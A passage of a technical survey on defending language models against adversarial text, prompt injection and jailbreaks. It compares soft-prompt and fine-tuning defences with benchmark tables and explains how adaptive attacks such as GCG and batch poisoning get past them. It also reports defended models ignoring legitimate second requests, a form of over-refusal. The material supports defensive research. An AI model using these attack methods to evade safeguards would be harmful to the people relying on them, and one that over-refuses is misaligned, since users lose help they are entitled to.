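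SST-2 has two labels in roughly equal numbers, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Accuracies of 16.6% and 5.1% are far below that because the attacker has pushed the predictions towards the wrong label. Anything that disrupts the attack will bring accuracy up towards 50%, whether or not the model has recovered the meaning of the text. The result for PWWS is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because the model does no better than chance on the altered texts, though it does on clean ones.

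The trigger result is far above chance. A shared correction should work best against triggers, because the same words precede every text and probably disturb the hidden states in a similar way. One P′ can then undo most of the damage for the whole batch. PWWS changes each review differently, so the errors may point in different directions.

### What the attention maps show

Yang and Liu looked at the attention in the top layer of GPT-2 to find out how the corrected prefix changes the model's behaviour. In one example, TextBugger misspelt the phrase "one from the heart", and the model with the original prefix showed a disordered attention pattern and chose the wrong label. Correcting the prefix spread attention almost evenly over the tokens and restored the right label.

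They compare this to a bag-of-words model, which averages the words of a text and ignores their order. If every token gets about the same weight, a single damaged token can't dominate the prediction. A true bag-of-words model couldn't distinguish "not good, just long" from "good, just not long". GPT-2 loses less information about word order, since its lower layers have already mixed information about neighbouring words into each hidden state.

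For universal triggers, the corrected prefix instead moved importance from the trigger words to the word that carries the opinion. In "lifts mates who It's just filler", the model gave most importance to the trigger words with the original prefix and to "filler" with the corrected one. Averaging would not have helped much here, because the three trigger words would still have had a large share of the importance. Yang and Liu report that both patterns were statistically significant across many texts, but caution that attention is not a fully reliable explanation of what a model does.

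A prefix cannot change the ratios between the text tokens' attention weights within its own layer, so the top layer's prefix vectors cannot have evened out the attention there. The change must come from lower layers, and the even attention is probably more a result of the repair in those layers than its cause.

### Were the attacks aimed at the corrected model?

*Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) distinguishes two ways of testing a defence. In a static evaluation, the researcher attacks one model and tests every other model on the resulting altered texts. In a targeted evaluation, the researcher runs the attack again on each model. The paper notes that many studies don't specify which they used, which has led to conflicting conclusions.

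Yang and Liu's test of the correction appears to have been static, meaning that the attack did not search for altered text while the correction was running. Neither their slides nor their written explanation of the method describes such a search. The slides show a single altered sentence, which gets the wrong label with the original prefix and the right one with the corrected prefix, and the trigger example works the same way.

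A static test is especially easy for this sort of defence to pass. PWWS stops as soon as the predicted label changes, so it leaves the review only just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Almost any change to the model might restore the correct label for some of those reviews. A useful control would be to add random numbers of about the same size as P′ to the prefix and measure how much robust accuracy that alone recovers. If the attacks on the adversarially trained models targeted their final weights, the 50.4% for the corrected prefix also comes from an easier test than the 30.5% and 48.4% for adversarial training.

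Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on Yang and Liu's method, or an independent replication of it. However, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) presents a strong attack on the image defence that the method derives from. That defence, from *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, also fits a subspace to each layer's hidden states and uses gradient descent at test time to move those states towards it, but it adds the corrections directly to the hidden states instead of using a prefix.

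The original paper reported 50% robust accuracy against very small changes to an image's pixels, made without using knowledge of the defence. It argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to reduce the corrections to zero, and because gradients through the correction process were too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues reject both arguments, since a defence can fail even when its corrections are not zero, and an attacker can use an approximate gradient instead.

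They rebuilt the defence on a small image classifier and first repeated the original kind of test, attacking the undefended model and feeding the altered images to the defended one. Robust accuracy was 34.5%, compared with 0% for the undefended model. Then they attacked the defended model itself. At each step, they ran the defence in full to get its corrections, held those corrections constant, and calculated how to change the image to raise the loss. This method ignores how the corrections change with the image, but it still reduced robust accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger version reduced it to 5.6%.

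They similarly treated eight other defences that optimise at test time. All nine defences were less robust than their papers had reported. Four made an already robust model weaker, and the rest brought minor improvements but required a lot of computation.

An adaptive test of Yang and Liu's method would be easier in one respect, because PWWS needs only the model's output probabilities and no gradient through the correction. A researcher could run PWWS on the complete system, letting the defence tune a new P′ for each candidate text. Universal triggers do rely on gradients, so for those the researcher could hold P′ fixed while choosing the next replacement word and then retune P′, much as Croce and colleagues did with images. The main obstacle is computing time.

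The method would not necessarily fall as far as its parent did. An attacker can't change a text by tiny amounts and must keep it readable, which leaves fewer ways to search for an error that the correction misses. Tramèr and colleagues similarly say that their attacks on the thirteen defences they broke showed the original evaluations were inadequate, and that some version of the underlying techniques may still improve robustness. But they put the burden of proof on those who propose a defence, and the 50.4% and 85.7% do not meet it, because they measure how well the correction handles attacks made for a different target. The figures for adversarial training are smaller, but probably closer to what a determined attacker would face.

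### Cost and shared batches

The correction takes 5 to 10 gradient steps per batch. Each step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, which take roughly the same amount of arithmetic when the weights are frozen. The final classification adds another forward pass. If the loss covers all the layers, each text therefore takes about as much computation as 11 to 21 ordinary forward passes. Larger batches use the hardware more efficiently, but every text still goes through every step.

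In practice, the slowdown can be worse than the number of passes implies. The image defence that Croce and colleagues attacked used five forward and four backward passes per prediction but ran 59 times slower than the undefended classifier in their measurements. The operator of a text classifier would also have to store the projection matrices. For one layer of GPT-2 medium, a full matrix has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, about twice as many as the whole prefix, although storing only the principal directions would take less space.

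Adversarial training is slow, but it happens only once, and the finished prefix then runs at normal speed on every text. Correction at test time avoids that training but needs extra passes for each text. This might be practical for a classifier that handles a few sensitive documents a day, but for one that filters millions of comments, the extra passes would soon take more time than was saved in training.

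Sharing P′ across a batch creates another problem, because the label a text receives can depend on which other texts are in the batch. In a public service, some of those texts may come from an attacker. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) studied this risk in image classifiers that adapt to each batch. When 5% of the images in a batch were malicious, the attacker could force a chosen wrong label on someone else's unaltered image more than 92% of the time. Those classifiers adapt differently from Yang and Liu's prefix, and nobody seems to have tried the attack on a shared prefix. But a shared prefix has the same weakness, because malicious texts contribute to the loss that determines P′ for the whole batch.

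Tuning a separate P′ for each text would close this gap. It would also fit the correction to the individual text, which should help most against attacks such as PWWS that change each text differently. But the operator would lose the efficiency of batching during the slowest part of the process.

### Successors

Later work on image-text models tunes prompts for one input at a time. *TAPT* (2024) protects CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. For each test image, it tunes prompts on both the text and image sides, partly by pulling the image's embedding towards statistics recorded in advance from a public dataset. These statistics play the same role as Yang and Liu's subspace. *TAME* (2026) extends TAPT with a bank of trained prompts, which it combines differently for each image. It was more robust than TAPT in tests on 11 datasets.

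Another image-text method, from *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026), tunes the prompt at test time. Its average accuracy was 58.6% on clean images and 40.3% under attack. The most robust training-time defence in the comparison matched it under attack but reached only 42.2% on clean images. The test-time method is slower because it has to extract attention patterns for each image.

For language models, the closest successor is the control method of Chen and colleagues, which drops both the prefix and the gradient steps. They consider repeated forward and backward passes impractical for large models. Under their simplifying assumptions, the best correction at each layer has an exact formula that engineers can work out before deploying the model. The subspaces come from correctly classified training texts, as in Yang and Liu's method, and retain 99% of the variation in the hidden states.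 The method adds negligible computation at test time.

The method is named after the PID controller, a standard device in industry. The controller's proportional term responds to the present error, its integral term to the errors accumulated so far, and its derivative term to how fast the error is changing. In a transformer, the integral term uses the sum of hidden states over the layers so far, and the derivative term uses the difference between the hidden states of one layer and the next. Yang and Liu's loss contains only the proportional term. Chen and colleagues used the proportional and derivative terms together in their experiments.

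They tested the correction on OPT-1.3B, an open language model from Meta with 1.3 billion weights. These are its accuracies on SNLI, in percent:

| Attack | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 88.7 |
| A2T (synonyms) | 49.2 | 63.3 |
| PSO (word substitution) | 48.0 | 60.1 |
| TextBugger | 17.6 | 41.8 |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 16.6 | 44.7 |

The correction adds about 20 percentage points on average under attack but takes away 2.5 points on clean text. Across smaller models such as BERT and RoBERTa, the average gain was nearly 10 points after standard training and about 5 after adversarial training. Adversarial training evidently fixes some of what the correction fixes, but not all of it.

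Chen and colleagues do not specify in their experimental set-up whether they attacked the corrected model or the original one, so their gains are open to the same doubt as Yang and Liu's. The doubt would be much easier to settle here than for Yang and Liu, because the formula is fixed in advance and the correction amounts to one extra matrix multiplication between layers. A researcher can therefore run TextFooler on the corrected model as on any other classifier.

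## Five trained tokens against prompt injection

The attacks in the previous section damage a text until a classifier mislabels it. In prompt injection the text stays readable, and the defence has to stop the model from following an instruction in it, such as the one to print "Hacked!" in the marathon test. Chen and colleagues, who supplied that test, try to do this with DefensiveToken, five trained embeddings placed before the whole input of a frozen language model. Against fixed attacks, it protects about as well as retraining the model's weights, but it is weaker against an attacker who searches for an injection that works.

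### Training the embeddings

DefensiveToken is prompt tuning with a soft prompt of five vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so training adjusts 20,480 numbers and leaves the model's eight billion weights unchanged. Ordinary prompt tuning teaches a model one task with a fixed instruction, but these vectors have to make the model follow the user's instruction, which changes from one input to the next, while ignoring any instruction in the data.

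The model also needs a way to tell the instruction from the data. Chen and colleagues use the markers already in each model's chat format, putting the user's instruction in the system part and the data in the user part. They assume that the attacker can add an instruction to the data and knows everything else, including the five embeddings, but cannot change anything outside the data.

The training set starts from about 51,000 instructions in Cleaned Alpaca, a public dataset. The undefended model writes its own answer to each one. Chen and colleagues then add an injection to the data in half of the samples. Half of the injections tell the model to ignore the earlier instruction. The others imitate a finished answer followed by a new instruction.

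Suppose the instruction is to translate into French and the data is "The library opens at nine." The undefended model answers "La bibliothèque ouvre à neuf heures." In the attacked version, the data goes on to tell the model to forget the translation and name a colour. The target answer is still the French sentence. The loss is

L(t) = −log p(y | [t; x])

where t stands for the five embeddings, x for the input with any injection, and y for the target answer. The model writes one token at a time, so the loss is a sum over the tokens of the answer. If the injection lowers the probability of "La" to 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts this to 0.11.

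On clean samples, the same loss keeps the model close to its usual answers, because the model wrote the target answers itself. Chen and colleagues consider this crucial for keeping the model useful. Training takes an hour on four A100 graphics processors, about as much computation as retraining the weights would need. Every attack used in training comes from one of two fixed templates, whereas min-max adversarial training searches for the worst injection at each step.

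### StruQ and SecAlign

The main alternatives to DefensiveToken change the model's weights. StruQ, as *LocalAlign* (2026) describes it, separates trusted commands from untrusted data with reserved tokens and trains the model to follow only the trusted part. DefensiveToken uses StruQ's loss and its mixture of clean and attacked samples. The comparison is unusually well controlled because Chen and colleagues could keep the loss and data fixed while training five embeddings, a LoRA add-on with 0.34% as many weights as the model, or the whole model.

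SecAlign also penalises the model for obeying the injection. Each attacked input x comes with a desired answer y₊, which follows the user's instruction, and an undesired answer y₋, which follows the injection. SecAlign's successor, Meta-SecAlign, has the undefended model write both. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, give the loss as

−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

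Here π(y|x) is the probability the model in training assigns to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the undefended model. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. Training lowers this loss by making y₊ more likely relative to y₋ than it was in the undefended model. StruQ's loss only makes the desired answer more likely.

### Fixed attacks on four models

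Chen and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Falcon3 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on five benchmarks:

- AlpacaFarm has 208 tasks with the "Hacked!" injection.
- SEP has about 9,100 tasks, each with its own unrelated question planted in the data.
- TaskTracker has 31,000 samples and varies where the injection appears.
- CyberSecEval2 has only 55 cases.
- InjecAgent has about 1,000 cases in which a model uses software tools. An attack succeeds if the model calls the attacker's tool.

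Usefulness is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the tested model's answer to a reference model's. The reference was GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaFarm and Llama 3 8B on SEP. The table gives averages over the four models, in percent. The "repeated instruction" column shows results for a simple written defence that restates the user's task after the data.

| Measure | No defence | Repeated instruction | DefensiveToken | StruQ, LoRA | StruQ, full fine-tuning | SecAlign, LoRA |
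|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AlpacaFarm | 74.6 | 68.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Attack success, SEP | 79.6 | 64.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 14.0 |
| Attack success, TaskTracker | 27.0 | 11.0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Attack success, CyberSecEval2 | 40.5 | 39.6 | 10.9 | 16.4 | 8.2 | 18.2 |
| Attack success, InjecAgent | 26.6 | 12.8 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Win rate, AlpacaFarm | 29.8 | 29.9 | 29.7 | 29.6 | 28.1 | 28.7 |
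| Win rate, SEP | 52.3 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 46.5 | 48.7 |

DefensiveToken stopped far more attacks than the written defence and lost almost no usefulness by this measure. Another baseline, TextGrad, used a language model to search for a more effective written prompt. For Llama 3, the prompt it found cut attack success on SEP to 3.5%, but the win rate fell from 50.0% to 1.1%. A model that gives useless answers can easily resist injections, so attack success and win rate need to be judged together.

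Small differences between the trained defences aren't informative. On AlpacaFarm, an attack success rate of 0.5% means one success in 208 attempts. When Chen and colleagues trained five sets of embeddings for Llama 3.1, attack success on SEP ranged from 1.5% to 4.2%.

The larger gap on InjecAgent comes mostly from Qwen2.5, where attack success with DefensiveToken was 15.8%, compared with 0.6% to 2.7% for the other three models. InjecAgent's prompts are very long, so five vectors may lose influence through the dilution described earlier. But the Llama models resisted well on the same long prompts, so length can't be the whole explanation.

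InjecAgent scores also depend heavily on the prompt format. *Heads of Security* (2026) found that the text format used to test SecAlign puts the tool definitions in the untrusted part of the input, which makes it harder for the model to call any tool. With this format, a low attack success rate doesn't show that the model can still do its job. Chen and colleagues used a similar format, so the same doubt may apply to their figures.

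### An attacker who searches

Chen and colleagues also ran greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which uses the model's gradients to choose a string to add after the injection. It resembles the search that Wallace and colleagues used for universal triggers. The attacker had the model's weights and the five embeddings, so this was an adaptive attack. Average attack success on AlpacaFarm was 95.2% without a defence and 48.8% with DefensiveToken. StruQ with full fine-tuning averaged 28.8%. The results for individual models varied widely:

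| Model | No defence | DefensiveToken | StruQ, full fine-tuning | SecAlign, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7 | 37.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 24.6 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| Falcon3 7B | 94.2 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.7 | 73.6 | 46.2 | 64.9 |

On the two Llama models, retraining the weights protected much better than training five embeddings, especially with SecAlign. On Falcon3, DefensiveToken did better than SecAlign. Every defence did worse on Falcon3 and Qwen2.5 than on the Llama models, so the choice of base model seems to matter about as much as the choice of defence. An average of 48.8% is also poor security in absolute terms, since an attacker can usually try more than once.

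GCG is a strict test in one respect, because it needs the model's weights, which few real attackers have. The strings it finds are unreadable, and Chen, Peng and colleagues point out that a simple filter can catch them. An attacker can avoid both problems by having a second language model write and revise the injection in ordinary language, but Chen and colleagues did not test DefensiveToken against this kind of attack.

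Such attacks have broken defences that retrain the weights, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, which were among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues bypassed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences for agents built on Qwen3-4B. The most successful fixed attack on each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, and the most successful adaptive attack averaged 41.8%. Meta-SecAlign was among the defences that looked strong against fixed attacks but did much worse against adaptive ones. Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had picked as vulnerable.

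Chen, Peng and colleagues report that the strongest adaptive attacks succeed more than 95% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, and they give two reasons. First, its loss keeps the trained model close to the undefended model, π₀, on attacked inputs, where π₀ follows the injection. They replace π₀(y|x) with the probability that π₀ assigns to the same answer when the injection is absent. Second, Meta-SecAlign trains on weak, fixed attacks. Their training instead generates 240 candidate injections for a sample and uses the strongest.

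With both changes, the attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks, was 8.8% when the attacker had 800 attempts per task, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. DefensiveToken avoids the first problem because its loss doesn't hold the model close to its undefended behaviour on attacked inputs. It still has the second problem because its two templates are no stronger than those used for Meta-SecAlign.

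### Varying the design

Chen and colleagues varied the number of embeddings on all four models. These are the attack success rates on AlpacaFarm, in percent, under fixed attacks:

| Embeddings | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Falcon3 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.4 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 93.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 70.2 | 38.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

A single vector is enough for the Llama models. A vector of 4,096 numbers probably can't hold a general method for recognising injections, so the frozen model must already distinguish the instruction from the data, and the vector probably makes it act on that distinction. Falcon3 and Qwen2.5 needed more vectors, perhaps because their original training had made the distinction less clear. Using 20 vectors instead of five lowered the win rate on three of the four models, by 0.4 to 2.3 points.

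The other comparisons used Llama 3.1, which has a win rate of 29.1% without a defence. When Chen and colleagues moved the embeddings to the end of the input, no attack succeeded, but the win rate fell to 10.7% with one embedding and 5.1% with five. At the start, it stayed above 28%. They suggest that embeddings work better at the start because they can attend to everything after them, but in these models each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. As with Li and Liang's prefixes, the likelier reason is that this attention mask lets embeddings at the end affect only the answer, after the model has read the injection.

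Random starting values worked better than real words, though Lester and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary tasks. With one embedding, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time from a random start and 7.7% of the time from the embedding of a space. With 20 embeddings, both starts stopped every attack, but the win rate was higher from random values (29.0%) than from spaces (25.9%). Starting from a written warning gave a win rate of 25.7%.

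Chen and colleagues link this to the size of the embeddings. The absolute values of the numbers in each embedding add up to an average of 34 for the model's real tokens and 4,332 for the trained ones, and they conclude that no real token is likely to work as well. But most of that size was there before training. The random starting values came from a standard normal distribution, in which the average absolute value is about 0.8, so a vector of 4,096 such numbers starts at about 3,270, and training added only about a third to that. Large vectors may still be easier to train, as Chen and colleagues propose. Scaling a real token's embedding by a factor of 100 before training would test this.

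The learning rate, which sets the step size in training, also made a large difference. With one embedding, a rate of 0.01 left attack success at 71.6%, no better than without a defence. A rate of 0.1 reduced it to 0.5%, and a rate of 1 gave 11.1%. A soft prompt that appears not to work may just have been trained with the wrong learning rate.

Training the embeddings with SecAlign's loss stopped every attack but made the answers worse. The win rate was 18.7% with one embedding, 26.8% with five and 19.6% with 20. With LoRA, the same loss gave 27.5%, close to the 27.6% for StruQ's loss. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few embeddings cannot learn the harder objective. But having too few embeddings can't be the only reason the answers got worse, since 20 did worse than five.

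### Marking the boundary

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LTBD*, put the trained embeddings somewhere else. They use four, which mark the beginning and end of the instruction I and the beginning and end of the data D:

[t₁; I; t₂; t₃; D; t₄]

The model's weights stay frozen, as in DefensiveToken. The embeddings now also mark where the untrusted text starts and stops. The loss is StruQ's plus 0.3 times a preference term, which rewards the model for giving y₊ a higher probability than y₋.

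In tests on the same four models, no fixed attack on AlpacaFarm succeeded. Attack success on SEP was 1.6% to 2.0%, compared with 2.8% to 6.7% for DefensiveToken, and the win rate was higher in seven of eight comparisons. The preference term didn't reduce the win rate on either of the two models where Zhao and colleagues tested its effect. A few embeddings can evidently learn from preferences when training also includes the ordinary loss.

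To isolate the effect of position, Zhao and colleagues put all four embeddings at the start and trained them with the ordinary loss. On Llama 3.1, attack success was 23.1% on AlpacaFarm and 33.8% on SEP, compared with 0.5% and 3.4% when the embeddings were at the boundaries. This gap doesn't settle whether position matters, because Chen and colleagues used the same model with a single embedding at the start and got 0.5% on AlpacaFarm. The four embeddings at the start must have trained unusually badly.

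The comparison with DefensiveToken itself is a better guide. On SEP, the boundary tokens reduced attack success from 2.8% to 2.0% for Llama 3.1, which is within the variation between Chen and colleagues' training runs, and from 6.7% to 1.6% for Falcon3. Marking the boundary therefore probably helps some models, but much less than the position test implies.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence and forges the boundary markers. The attack succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on every model, but the training data had included the same five forgery patterns, and the attacker did not search for others. The researchers report no results from this test for GCG or for InjecAgent, where DefensiveToken did worst compared with retrained weights.

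### Tests by other researchers

In *Semantic Overlays*, Penman (2026) tested DefensiveToken and Meta-SecAlign on Llama 3.1 8B while developing a rival defence. Both reduced the model's usefulness more than their developers had reported. One test used a different way of scoring SEP. The extra question appears either in the data, where the model should ignore it, or in the user's instruction, where the model should answer it. The undefended model answered the user's extra question 91.3% of the time, compared with 78.7% with Meta-SecAlign and 55.3% with DefensiveToken. DefensiveToken's five embeddings had apparently made the model more likely to ignore second requests in general, including legitimate ones.

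Penman also had a judge compare each defended model's answers with those of the undefended model on 805 everyday instructions. A score of 50% would mean no difference. DefensiveToken scored 39.6% and Meta-SecAlign 31.6%. Chen and colleagues had found almost no loss on the same instructions, but they compared each model with GPT-4 Turbo, which beat both the defended and undefended versions most of the time. A direct comparison is more likely to reveal a small decline. The loss is a reason for operators to leave the embeddings out of requests that involve no untrusted data.

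DefensiveToken and Meta-SecAlign both had near-zero attack success rates on TaskTracker and AlpacaFarm, but they were less effective on TensorTrust, a collection of attacks that people wrote to get past a model guarding an access code. TensorTrust attacks succeeded 68.9% of the time against the undefended model, 36.5% with DefensiveToken, and 43.2% with Meta-SecAlign. The defenses probably did worse here because these attacks look less like the training examples.

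*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests DefensiveToken on a task where a language model reads several people's opinions on a policy question, one of which contains an injection, and writes a statement of their consensus. In 57.9% of cases, the injection changed whether the statement agreed with the policy, disagreed or was ambiguous. Using 20 DefensiveTokens on a Llama 3.1 model that had already had preference training reduced this rate to 46–47%. A version of SecAlign gave about the same result.

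Another of Gudiño-Rosero's results suggests a different explanation for this apparent failure to generalise. A separate detector found and deleted over 99% of the injections, yet the statements still changed in 47.7% of cases. Most of the remaining errors therefore seem to occur because the model has difficulty working out the majority view, which no defence against injection would fix. Training the model to count the opinions before writing, together with the detector and a structured summary of each opinion, reduced the rate to 20.2%.

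Penman's own defence also keeps the language model frozen. It adds a small adapter at the input of every layer except the first, and the adapters change only the hidden states of untrusted text. With this defence, only 4.4% of the TensorTrust attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded. On another model, Qwen3.5-9B, GCG still succeeded on 72% of 50 AlpacaFarm tasks, but 300 steps of adversarial training, which changed only the adapters, reduced this to 14%. DefensiveToken might also benefit from adversarial training, though its 20,480 trained numbers leave far less room for improvement than the adapters' 49 million.

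## Fixed and input-dependent prompts against jailbreaks

In a jailbreak the attacker writes the whole request, so a defence has no boundary between instruction and data to rely on. The trained vectors must make the model refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones that look very similar. Early defences used a fixed prompt, with the same vectors or words for every input. Of two newer ones, one decides during the answer whether to insert the vectors, and the other computes a new vector from each request.

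### Moving requests along a refusal direction

Many developers start every conversation with a written safety prompt that tells the model to be helpful and avoid harmful content. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied how these prompts work in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. They used GPT-3.5 to generate 100 pairs of questions that share a verb, such as how to construct a sturdy bridge and how to construct a false narrative. They ran the questions through eight open chat models of about 7 billion weights each and recorded the last token's hidden state in the top layer.

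Even without a safety prompt, the hidden states of harmful and harmless questions formed two fairly distinct groups. Written safety prompts shifted both groups in a direction that makes refusal more likely, but did not noticeably separate them further. With one written prompt, Llama 2 refused 21% of harmless questions at least once in 20 attempts, up from 4%.

Zheng and colleagues' method, directed representation optimisation (DRO), trains a soft prompt to move the two groups in opposite directions. It first uses principal component analysis to reduce each hidden state x to four numbers, g(x). A logistic regression fitted to the model's actual refusals then gives each state a refusal score:

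f(x) = w · g(x) + b

The vector w is the refusal direction. The soft prompt starts as the embeddings of a written safety prompt. If x₀ is a question's hidden state with that starting prompt and x_θ its hidden state with the trained one, training has changed the refusal score by

Δ = f(x_θ) − f(x₀)

The loss is −log σ(Δ) for a harmful question and −log(1 − σ(Δ)) for a harmless one, where Δ is the change in the score. At the start, Δ is 0 and both losses are 0.69. If training raises the score by 2, the loss falls to 0.13 for a harmful question but rises to 2.13 for a harmless one. One fixed prompt can lower both losses because its effect on each token depends on that token's attention query.

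A second loss term does the same with a score for harmfulness instead of refusal. A third penalises changes to the hidden state outside the four chosen directions, which keeps the model's answers useful. These are the results in percent, averaged over the eight models:

| Measure | No prompt | Written prompt | Ordinary prompt tuning | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions answered (MaliciousInstruct) | 46.9 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
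| Harmful commands followed (AdvBench) | 49.4 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| The same commands with a GCG string | 54.1 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| Win rate on ordinary requests | 65.9 | 62.5 | 56.3 | 63.5 |

DRO also reduced refusals of new harmless questions from 7.1% with the written prompt to 2.0%, and it needed only the 200 generated questions for training. However, most of the protection came from the written prompt. The GCG test was also easy, because Zheng and colleagues attacked all eight models with strings optimised on Llama 2, which were not optimised against the trained prompt.

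The trained vectors stayed very close to their starting values. Replacing each vector with its nearest real token almost always recovered the original safety prompt. A soft prompt can evidently be useful without being as far from ordinary words as DefensiveToken's very large embeddings.

### Searching for real tokens

Two other fixed defences search for a string of real tokens. PAT, from *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024), alternately improves an attack string and a 15-token defensive prefix. RPO, from *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024), searches for a 20-token suffix and switches every 50 steps to whichever of three kinds of attack currently works best.

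A developer can use a prefix of real tokens with a model available only through an API, whereas a soft prompt requires access to the embeddings. A PAT prefix trained on two open models reduced GCG's success rate against GPT-3.5 from 92% to 4%.

The PAT and RPO papers both include adaptive tests. On Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, GCG succeeded against PAT 1% of the time when the attacker didn't know the prefix and 23% when the attacker did. Zhou and colleagues found that adaptive attacks on RPO succeeded at most 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues later found that stronger adaptive attacks on RPO succeeded at least 96% of the time.

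*Soft Begging* (Ostermann, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes training soft prompts to make a model produce its normal output even when the input contains an attack. An operator could train one prompt for each type of attack and combine them, or use a filter to choose among them. The paper is an extended abstract with an evaluation plan but no results, and nobody appears to have tested the full proposal since. DefensiveToken's training is similar to the simplest version of the proposal, but covers only prompt injection.

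### Inserting a prompt during the answer

*SafetyReminder*, by Tang, Xin and colleagues, studies models that take both images and text. They noticed that a jailbroken model often gives a harmful answer and then ends with a warning that the activity is illegal or dangerous. In the answers they studied, such safety-related words appeared mostly at the beginning and end. Their method, SAPT, tries to make the model refuse earlier by inserting a soft prompt into the answer while the model is writing it.

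SAPT uses four trained vectors and a small classifier that reads the top hidden state. After every 16 tokens of the answer, the program adds the four vectors and runs the classifier. If the classifier's score for harmfulness is above 0.8, the vectors stay and the model continues from them, ideally with a refusal. Otherwise the program removes them and the answer continues as it would have without them. The vectors are the same for every input, and only the decision to keep them depends on the request and the answer so far.

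The training set has 256 harmful and 256 harmless examples, each including the beginning of an answer. The target continuation is a refusal if the answer is harmful and the rest of the original answer if it is harmless. A second loss term rewards hidden states that the classifier labels correctly.

Both loss terms mattered. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the full method cut average attack success over four tests from 78.4% without a defence to 6.2%, while training with the classifier term alone cut it only to 74.7%. A prompt can evidently make a request easier to recognise as harmful without making the model refuse it. Zheng and colleagues found a similar result with DRO, where training without the refusal term reduced the share of harmful questions answered only from 9.8% to 7.8%.

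These are attack success rates in percent, averaged over three sets of harmful requests and three optimised attacks. ASTRA is an alternative defence that steers hidden states away from directions associated with attacks.

| Model | No defence | DRO | ASTRA | SAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.1 | 62.0 | 13.3 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.0 | 43.0 | 7.8 | 4.7 |

SAPT barely changed scores on a benchmark of ordinary image questions. LLaVA refused 3.7% of those questions, up from 2.3%, and Qwen2-VL refused 4.1%, up from 3.7%.

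An earlier version of the work, *The Safety Reminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), compares SAPT with an ordinary soft prompt that stays at the input and was trained on the same data. On LLaVA, harmful requests succeeded 3.9% of the time against the ordinary prompt and 3.2% against SAPT. But when the attacker had also altered the image, the rates were 61.8% and 3.6%. On Qwen2-VL, the ordinary prompt lowered the score on image questions from 59.0 to 31.3, while SAPT lowered it only to 55.8.

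SAPT differs from the ordinary prompt in where the vectors go and in having a classifier that decides when to use them, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. The classifier probably explains most of the difference on harmless questions, since most of the time it doesn't apply the vectors. The classifier also makes generation about 10% slower. Its first check comes after 16 tokens, so an operator who streams answers may already have shown the start of a harmful one.

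### Computing a vector from the request

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, make the vector itself depend on the request. Their method, DDPO, adds a deep prompt to a frozen model as P-tuning v2 does, but at only one layer, and a small network computes it anew for each input. It works as follows:

1. Run a set of harmful and harmless prompts through the model. At each layer, compare the last token's hidden state for every harmful prompt with that for every harmless one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
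2. Choose the layer N where the average similarity is lowest.
3. When a user's request arrives, add an empty placeholder position to it and run it through the first N layers. An attention mask prevents the placeholder from affecting anything.
4. Feed the hidden state of the request's last token at layer N into a network with two layers and 512 hidden units. The network outputs one vector, e.
5. Put e in the placeholder's position, lift the mask and run the remaining layers.
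6. Reuse the same e for every further token of the answer.

The chosen layers were 62% to 81% of the way up the model. This agrees with the idea that a model's middle and upper layers represent the meaning of a request better than its lowest ones. The similarity score is a rough guide to separation because it also falls when hidden states become more varied in general. Subtracting it from the average similarity within each group would give a better measure. Obidov and colleagues do not report how well the defence works at other layers.

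Training changes only the small network. The loss is

L = λ₁ L_harmful + λ₂ L_benign

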